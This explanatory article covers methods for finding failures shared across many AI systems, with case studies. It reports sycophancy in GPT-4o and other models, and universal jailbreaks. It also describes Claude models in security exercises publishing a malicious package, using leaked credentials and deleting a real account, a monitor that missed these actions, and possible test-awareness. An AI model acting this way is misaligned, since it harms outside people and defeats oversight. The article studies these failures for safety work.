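# Detecting Failures That Recur Across Many AI Systems

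## What it means to test a population of AI systems

Most AI safety testing looks at one product at a time. A company tests its chatbot or coding assistant, releases it, and repairs it when something goes wrong. Testing a population means running the same tests on many AI systems, usually from competing developers, and looking for failures that several of them share. The population is whichever set of systems the tester wants to draw conclusions about, such as every chatbot on sale in one country or every model that a hospital might buy. Some of this testing already happens. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests leading systems before and after release, and its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of such work.

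### Models, systems and the evidence about them

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers usually produce one by training it on data rather than writing out rules. Most people use models only as part of an AI system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4o is a model that OpenAI put into it in May 2024. Two companies can build on the same model and see different failures if only one of them filters the outputs.

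An agent is an AI that plans and acts over many steps with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents. An agent that fails may delete a file before anyone notices the mistake, whereas a chatbot that fails gives a bad answer, which somebody may or may not act on.

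Evidence about failures comes from four sources, two of which are benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run the same way on each system. Benchmark results are easy to compare, but they cover only the failures that the designers thought of. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs or situations in which a system fails. A good red team finds failures that nobody anticipated, but because it adapts its search to each system, its results for two systems may not be comparable.

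The other two sources, incidents and monitoring, are closer to real use. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to real harm or took an unauthorized action. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Monitoring means inspecting systems while they run, usually by examining transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the messages, the calls to outside tools and any reasoning the model wrote down.

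A failure mode is a describable way of going wrong that can occur more than once, so it is more general than a single bad output. It counts as a recurring failure when testers find it in several systems, more often than they would by chance.

### One incident and its patch

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users even when agreeing did them no good. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the usual cycle of incident, investigation and patch.

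The update had scored well on OpenAI's test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

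OpenAI's early assessment was that the sycophancy came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One was a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply, so this signal probably pulled the model toward agreement, while the changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch.

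OpenAI's repair was a patch, meaning that it fixed one system in response to one failure. It was quick for a patch, and it gave the company a test it had lacked. But every step concerned OpenAI's own model, so the account doesn't show whether Claude or Gemini had the same fault, whether they had had it for longer, or whether their users had just not complained. OpenAI could have tried the same prompts on its rivals' public chatbots, but it could not have inspected their training.

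*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on the same requests for personal advice. One set of requests consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average. Across all the requests, the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than humans did. Because there were so many replies to score, the researchers used a judge model, which is a language model that classifies the outputs of other models.

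At the least, OpenAI had fixed one instance of a much more widespread problem, though the study by Cheng and colleagues does not match its incident exactly. They counted explicit approval of what a user had done, which is narrower than the general eagerness to please that OpenAI rolled back, and their human baseline came from Reddit and professional columnists. They also did not trace the behavior to thumbs-up feedback in other developers' training. But in their experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, so any developer who trains on user approval is liable to face the same pressure toward sycophancy.

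Sometimes one company's incident leads another to search its own records. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases from the company's records and encouraged other laboratories to search theirs. Such searches are informal and begin only after something has gone wrong somewhere.

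### Many systems, or many runs

Testing "at scale" can mean examining many different systems or running one system a very large number of times, and the two have little to do with each other.

OpenAI has done the latter to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a candidate model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

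Tests need to be large because some failures are rare. Suppose a model fails once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one failure, and the tester would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance. A product that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce the failure about ten times daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same problem, in which a model gives safe answers throughout a small trial and then reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. Any statement about how often a failure happens also needs to include the number of uses or runs it is based on.

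However many runs a tester does on one system, such as a GPT model, they cannot show that another, such as Gemini, shares its failure. That requires testing more systems, though a common failure doesn't need especially many runs on each. Cheng and colleagues' three sets of prompts totaled fewer than 12,000. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives another example of a shared failure. AISI researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, and found them in every system they tested.

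A failure can be both rare and shared, in which case the number of runs needed to catch it in every system grows with the number of systems. A tester would need roughly 300 million runs to have a good chance of catching a one-in-10-million failure in each of ten systems.

### The failure matrix

The basic tool for seeing shared failures is a table with a row for each system and a column for each test. Each cell contains 1 if the system failed the test and 0 if it passed. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) calls this table the failure matrix, though it uses rows for tests and columns for systems. In the layout used here, a column of all 1s is a systemic failure, a test that every system in the population fails. The term is unrelated to "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act, which refers to risks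 from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

Suppose four models take five tests, and each model fails exactly one. In Population A they all fail the same test.

| Population A | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Model 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

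In Population B each model fails a different one.

| Population B | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Model 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80% |

Every model scores 80% in both tables, so the scores alone show no difference. But Population A has a systemic failure on test 3 and Population B has none, and for the people affected by the models' decisions, this difference is most of what matters. Toups and colleagues give a hiring example in which three companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job offers, but if each company rejects different people, every candidate still gets an offer.

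Population A's results would be unlikely if the models failed independently, meaning that one model's failure on a test made another's no more or less likely. If each model independently fails 20% of the time, all four will fail a given test with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or one test in 625. In Population A, all four fail one test in five. If each model instead fails exactly one of the five tests, chosen at random, all four failures land on the same test 0.8% of the time and on four different tests 19.2% of the time. Population A therefore needs a special explanation, while Population B does not.

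Real systems have unequal error rates, so the baseline for a systemic failure is the product of those rates. In audit data from 2020 to 2022, which Toups and colleagues reanalyzed, three commercial speech recognizers got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings in one dataset wrong. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. These systems are long out of date, but the calculation is the same for any set of systems. An excess over the baseline doesn't establish the cause, because the three systems may have had something in common or some recordings may just have been hard.

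A matrix of 0s and 1s also hides differences of degree. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold, and that for two of the models the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Whether those two get a 0 or a 1 depends on the budget the tester allows the attacker. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but those jailbreaks may have differed greatly in how hard they were to find.

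### The claim to examine

A developer ordinarily sees only its own row of the matrix. Toups and colleagues point out that in many cases no company can observe how the others' systems decide. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the study, told Stanford HAI in *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that providers may not know their systems are all failing the same people.

Improving one system can leave the number of systemic failures, the inputs that every system gets wrong, unchanged. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment classifier cut its error rate on one dataset by 2.5 percentage points. It newly succeeded on 78 texts that all three commercial systems had got wrong, but newly failed on 78 others that its two competitors also got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, systemic failures made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected but only about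 10% of the improvement. Companies working alone may neglect these cases, or the cases may be harder, in which case companies working together might not fix them either.

The argument for testing populations is that failures recur across AI systems, that testers can find the recurring ones early, and that developers handle them better together than separately. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Sycophancy did recur, but Cheng and colleagues measured it across 11 models only after ChatGPT's users had run into it, so the case is not evidence that testers can find such failures early. On joint handling, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but collaborate on aviation safety information. The comparison makes cooperation among AI rivals plausible, but it doesn't show that cooperating would improve their repairs. That claim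 is the hardest to check, because it requires comparing the repairs companies made together with the ones they would have made alone.

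## When two failures count as the same failure

The 11 sycophantic models that Cheng and colleagues tested share one failure if similar behavior is enough to make failures the same. If the same kind of training must also have produced that behavior, nobody yet knows how many of the 11 qualify.

### Symptom, mechanism and cause

A symptom is what an observer sees, such as a wrong answer or a deleted file. A mechanism is the step at which the system went wrong, such as misreading the question. A cause is whatever made that step go wrong, and it may lie in the training data, the training method or even the test.

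Suppose four chatbots give the wrong total for the same word problem.

| Chatbot | Symptom | Mechanism | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong total | Misread the question | Ambiguous wording |
| 2 | Wrong total | Misread the question | Too little training on long questions |
| 3 | Wrong total | Slipped in the arithmetic | Errors in a public training dataset |
| 4 | Wrong total | Used the wrong formula | Errors in the same dataset |

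If we classify failures by symptom, all four chatbots have the same failure. If we classify them by mechanism, only chatbots 1 and 2 share a failure, and if we classify them by cause, only chatbots 3 and 4 do. The failure matrix records only symptoms, so all four would get a 1 in the same column.

Real failures divide in much the same way. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, gave three models 100 real software problems, three times each, and examined the 243 failed attempts by hand. The benchmark scored all of these the same way, as repairs that did not pass the tests. The researchers sorted them into five stages of work and found that models went wrong most often in planning the repair and least often in locating the fault.

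Some of the repairs were correct, but the testing software rejected them over superficial differences or requirements that the task never mentioned. A fault in a benchmark can therefore look like a failure that many models share. The remedies also differed. Telling the models about the hidden requirements reduced the failures that came from the testing software, while Jiang and colleagues recommend giving models that lack specialist knowledge a way to look up documentation.

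### Sorting wrong answers by what went wrong

Reading failures by hand is slow, so *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to do it. Its method, ErrorMap, starts from the records of a finished benchmark run and has three steps.

1. A judge model receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement. Then it picks out the first major error and gives it a short label, such as "Incomplete solution set". The researchers chose the first error because an early mistake tends to spoil everything after it.
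2. A language model reads a batch of these labels and proposes categories, which it revises as it reads further batches.
3. A language model assigns each label to the one category that fits best. Repeating steps 2 and 3 within a category produces subcategories.

ErrorAtlas is a list of 17 categories that the researchers produced by applying ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all. The table below shows some of the categories.

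| Category | Share of failures | Models (of 83) | Datasets (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 82 | 31 |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | 70 | 27 |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 56 | 25 |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 54 | 22 |
| Inappropriate refusal | 1.4% | 25 | 8 |
| Error detection failure | 0.7% | 11 | 6 |

The category in the first row is so broad that its appearance in 82 models doesn't show that they share a failure. It covers about a thousand failures, and a category that large will turn up in nearly every model by chance. It includes GPT-4o's answer to a question about what the drug Tasmar contains, which explained what the drug does but left out the inactive ingredients. It also includes a case where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three solutions to an equation but gave only one. A developer who fixed the first failure would have little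 reason to think the second was fixed too.

The categories also mix symptoms with mechanisms. "Output formatting error" describes what the answer looks like, while "logical reasoning error" describes how the model went wrong. None of the categories identifies a cause in training, which the judge cannot see.

ErrorMap found that about 44% of errors on three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning had little to do with reasoning. These errors were often miscalculations, miscounts or incomplete answers. Two models that fail the same reasoning question may therefore be failing for different reasons.

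To validate the categories, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues first checked coverage and found that the categories accounted for 95.2% of the failures. They then showed a second model each sampled failure with two categories, the assigned one and another picked at random, and the model chose the assigned one about 92% of the time. This test is easy, since the random category will often be obviously wrong and guessing would score 50%. A comparison with human work on the benchmark MMLU-Pro is more persuasive. ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors was close to one that the benchmark's creators had made by hand, though this comparison covers only one model and one benchmark.

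Other failure taxonomies (lists of failure categories) start from the whole system instead of the answer. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts fifteen failure modes by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in its input and context, or in the surrounding software. If a chatbot guesses wrong about what a vague request means, ErrorAtlas would probably classify the failure as a specification misinterpretation, which is a fault of the model. Vinay classifies it as an input failure and warns that engineers often mistake it for bad reasoning. An engineer who blames the model might retrain it, while one who blames the input might have the system ask the user what they meant.

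### Sorting tests by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) avoids most of this interpretation by largely ignoring the content of wrong answers. It puts two tests in the same group when the same models fail both, which amounts to comparing columns of the failure matrix. For example, if Models 1 and 2 fail an algebra question and a coding task, and Models 3 and 4 pass both, the two tests go in the same group.

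Saban used 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six public benchmarks, and grouped the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four newer models had failed. Similarity in the tasks' wording had only a small effect on the grouping. Most of the 25 resulting groups mixed tasks from different benchmarks.

To test whether the groups would hold for a new model, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and predicted which groups the left-out model would mostly fail. Copying the record of the most similar model gave the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.88, meaning that a group the model failed ranked above one it did not fail 88% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and a majority vote of the other models gave 0.74. So models fail in patterns that carry over from one to another. The left-out models were no more capable than the rest of the pool, though, and Saban doesn't claim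 that the groups would predict the failures of much stronger models.

Saban also asked how few tasks a tester needs to rank a new model's weak spots, from the group it fails most to the group it fails least. Saban measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| How the tester picks tasks | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
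|---|---|---|---|---|
| To cover FailureScope's groups | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread across the benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

With 50 tasks, FailureScope did far better than random selection. By 100 tasks, spreading them across the benchmarks did about as well as FailureScope, and by 500, random selection had nearly caught up. Part of FailureScope's early lead comes from the test's design, because the methods had to recover a ranking of FailureScope's own groups, and only FailureScope makes sure to sample those groups. The result is still useful to a tester who can run only a few dozen tasks.

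I would be more cautious about treating the groups as failure modes.

In Saban's matrix, 55% of the cells were empty, and Saban filled them with each model's average. Some of the remaining scores are strange, such as GPT-5.4 failing 96% of a group of business-governance questions when the older Llama-3 70B failed 7%. Saban ran the six commercial models directly but took the others' results from a public leaderboard. A difference in scoring could therefore explain the gap, but FailureScope would still report it as a failure that the commercial models share. In a separate set of conversations, only GPT-5.4 failed one group, and Saban attributes those failures to the testing software. Even with perfect scoring, two tests can share a pattern of failures just because both are hard.

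### How the method changes the count

Both methods give different results when their details change. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the judge's prompt and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. The two labels described different errors in 25 pairs. When they rebuilt the categories with a smaller model and half the sample, the new list matched only 52% of the original categories, though it included eight of the ten most common. They changed the model and the sample together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

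Some disagreement is unavoidable, because one mistake can fit two descriptions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome. The model may have a fact wrong or have confused the roles of two molecules.

FailureScope uses a language model only to name its groups. Saban argues that the groups are useful whatever their names, but the names matter to anyone planning a repair. When a second model labeled 15 groups from an earlier version, it disagreed with the first on four, each time over whether the failing models lacked knowledge or had reasoned badly. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.25. The number of groups also varied, from 8 to 25, depending on how much weight Saban gave to the wording of the tasks.

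Whether two failures count as the same depends at least as much on how detailed the labels are as on which model assigns them. One answer in ErrorAtlas left out how John of Brienne became King of Jerusalem. This failure is labeled "Missing Historical Basis", which falls under "Background Context Omission", then "Missing Contextual Details", and finally "Missing Required Element". Failures with the broadest label occur in 82 models, but those with the narrowest may occur in just one.

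Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProbeLLM* that models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864. They conclude that such models fail in more diverse ways, but the method may also find more clusters simply because it has more errors to group. Comparing models' failure modes therefore requires a fixed list of categories and similar numbers of failures. A recurrence that appears at only one level of detail deserves some suspicion.

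### One failure mode or two?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) presents a harder case. It covers four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where the task is to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment gave them access.

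Even the number of events depends on whether one counts incidents, runs or models. In July, Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs, and four of those runs affected the same organization. By September, the count was four incidents, seven runs and four models, all in one partner's environment.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

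Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with nearly the same name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. In its reasoning, the model described the site as real, with real users, but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable.

These failures share a symptom, an attack on a real system outside the exercise, but they seem to have different mechanisms. Mythos 5 was wrong about whether the target was real, and Opus 4.7 was wrong about whether it had permission. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from the point of each edit. A dash in the table means Anthropic reported no such test.

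| Change to the transcript | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hints that the target was real | No significant change in behavior | Contact with the real site went from 69% to 67% |
| Plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route | — |
| Notice on the site that access was not permitted | — | Contact fell to 23%, nearly all of it reading |
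| Instruction from the user about what was off limits | Stopped at once in 90% of replays | Stopped in all replays |

The split is less clear than the models' reasoning suggests. A statement that the site was real would have given Opus 4.7 no new information, which supports counting two failures. But a clear instruction about limits stopped both models. The effect faded quickly with Mythos 5, and only 40% of replays stopped when the instruction came three turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same fading in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

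If this is one failure mode, the natural fix is outside the model, by cutting off the internet, blocking attempts to leave the test environment, and stating the limits clearly. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation would not cover every case of the symptom, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which AISI had deliberately switched the internet on, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

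If there are two failure modes, each needs its own training. Mythos 5 would have to learn to weigh evidence fairly about whether a situation is real, and Opus 4.7 would have to learn to check that it has permission. Training only the first skill could produce a model that correctly recognizes a real company and attacks it anyway.

Another reason to count them separately is that the same monitor detected them at very different rates. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. A developer who had tested the monitor only on the Opus 4.7 incident would have wrongly expected it to work on both.

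The failures may also share a single mechanism. Anthropic describes a general recklessness, in which models keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. The other two incidents partly fit this description. An internal research model attacked outside systems after its own target had shut down, but when Anthropic replayed that moment with a penalty-free way to quit, the model always quit within four turns. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for giving up didn't work. On this view, the fix is to teach models when to stop and give them a way to do it. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more exercises about respecting boundaries, some of which reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1.

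It makes sense to count the two failures as one when detecting them, because a search for attacks on real systems will find every version. But a developer should test for each separately before calling the problem fixed.

All of this relies partly on after-the-fact explanations, which can change. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have believed its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that account, saying Claude's own statements did not justify such strong claims about its beliefs. Asking the models afterwards did not settle the matter. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of replies that it had authorization, but always conceded that it had none when Anthropic asked who had granted it. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of replies when the question came as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. The replays are better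 evidence because they measure what changes a model's behavior, though they start partway through an attack and can't fully reproduce the original conditions. Anthropic found no single root cause in training.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether the failure has gone away. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If training is the reason, the failure has become rarer, but if the models recognized the test, it may be as common as before in real use.

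## Why different models fail in the same places

The speech recognizers that Toups and colleagues studied failed on the same recordings far more often than their error rates would predict if they failed independently. It is unclear whether shared flaws or difficult recordings caused this. Engineers faced the same question decades earlier with hand-written software.

### Independently written programs

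Engineers protect against breakdowns by adding spares, so a plane with three copies of a part can lose one and keep flying. A common-cause failure defeats this protection by disabling several copies at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed when a single mode of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system.

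N-version programming applies the idea of spares to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the output that most of them produce. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million runs. Airbus used a form of this method with two programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310.

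Knight and Leveson tested whether the failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

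In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, covering 23 models, and kept the same entry test and number of inputs.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the entry test | 27 | 48 |
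| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Tests that two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Worst program's share of all failures | 51% | 56% |

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as chance predicts, and the agents' programs 3.7 times as often. The agents' ratio looks low mainly because one program failed so often that its failures would overlap with the others' fairly often by chance. The 17 programs written in Rust had 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected by chance.

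Many of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line and form an angle of 180 degrees. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of the agents used the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

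Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the 1986 result. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing critics of misdescribing their work. They had claimed only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method is useless, and the agents' results support this. When Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 per million to 131. That is an improvement, but the average would have been below one if the programs had failed independently.

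### Some inputs are hard for everyone

The students and the agents had learned to program in very different ways, and both stumbled on geometry. This suggests that some joint failures come from the task itself. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the standard mathematical account, which the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee developed for N-version programming:

P(both fail) = (A's average failure rate × B's average failure rate) + covariance

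The covariance is positive when the inputs A tends to fail are also the ones B tends to fail. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each fail 2% of the easy questions and 38% of the hard ones, and their failures are otherwise unrelated. Each model fails 20% of the test, so the baseline for joint failure is 4%. But both models fail 0.04% of the easy questions and 14.4% of the hard ones, or 7.2% of the whole test. That is almost twice the baseline, even though neither model has influenced the other.

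Toups and colleagues checked how well differences in difficulty could explain the results of their audit of commercial systems. For difficulty to explain them, the systems would have to fail on about a quarter of the examples at roughly 3.5 times their overall rate, which the researchers considered extreme. They also looked at photographs of facial expressions that ten people had labeled. The systems all failed together more often on photographs where the people disagreed, but they also all failed on some where everyone agreed.

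Toups and colleagues compared two diagnostic models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. The models failed together more often than chance predicts on the photographs that both dermatologists got wrong, but not on those that both got right. So photographs that were hard for people account for some of the overlap in the models' failures. The dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did.

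Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern of the models' joint failures, though. The joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists' errors did not differ significantly by skin tone. If the photographs of dark skin were harder to read, the doctors' errors should have shown the same pattern, so the models probably shared some weakness of their own. A shortage of dark skin in their training data is an obvious candidate, but the study did not test it.

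### Measuring agreement on wrong answers

Two models may both miss a question only because it is hard. If they also choose the same wrong answer, that is stronger evidence of a connection between them. Error agreement measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If two models both miss 100 questions and give the same wrong answer to 60 of them, their error agreement is 60%.

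In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, for every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They then used regression to estimate how much various similarities between two models increase that rate.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
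| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average error agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement from random guessing | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of sharing a developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than having the same developer in whether two models made the same errors. A buyer who picks the two best models from rival companies may therefore get less variety than expected. The models tested are now well behind the frontier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

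The random-guessing baseline is also too low. It assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but a well-written question usually has one that attracts both people and models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a better baseline. For each pair of models, it estimates how tempting each question's wrong answers are from how often the other 36 models in the study gave matching wrong answers.

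Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity over all the questions, not only the ones both models miss. This creates a different problem, because two accurate models will agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

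If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, and every question has n options, then:

Chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The first term covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both pick the same wrong option. With four options, two models that are 90% accurate will agree on 81.3% of questions by chance, while two that are 50% accurate will agree on only 33.3%. If each pair actually agrees on 81.3%, the accurate pair scores 0, because it agrees no more often than chance predicts, and the other pair scores 0.72. The full version also uses the probability that a model assigns to each option. Suppose a question has two options, and one model gives the first option 51% while the other gives it 49%. The full version counts them as agreeing about half the time, whereas comparing only their final answers would count as complete disagreement.

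Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Of the pairs of solutions they compared, 65.9% failed the same tests significantly more often than chance predicts. But the weaker models' failures were the most alike and the stronger models' failures were more distinctive, which seems to contradict the two earlier studies.

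Both findings could be true, because the studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues recorded which tests each program failed, but not whether two programs gave the same wrong output. Strong models might fail together less often but give the same wrong output more often when they do. The choice of problems may also matter. Nogueira and colleagues left out 824 problems that most of the models' solutions had failed badly, and strong models might well fail together on those. Whether models become more alike as they improve therefore seems to depend on the task and the measure.

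### How many independent models ten models are worth

A company might ask ten models the same question and take the average or the majority answer. If the models' errors are correlated, it gets less benefit than the number suggests. The effective number of independent models is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

N is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The formula comes from the variance of an average. When errors are independent, averaging N of them divides the variance by N, but when they are correlated, part of the variance remains no matter how many are averaged.

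*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r for four small open models on questions with two possible answers. Between runs of the same model, r averaged 0.68, so ten runs are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more runs barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.5. Between different models, r was about 0.40, so ten different models would be worth about 2.2 independent ones.

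Nogueira and colleagues found a similar limit in code. Majority votes among three or five programs from different models delivered only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% to 27% when one model wrote all the programs. Using different models helps, but each additional model adds much less than it would if its failures were independent.

The formula describes the average question. Ten models with a low average correlation can still all share a particular dangerous failure, so a tester shouldn't use the effective number to decide how many models to test for that failure.

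### Which causes the evidence supports

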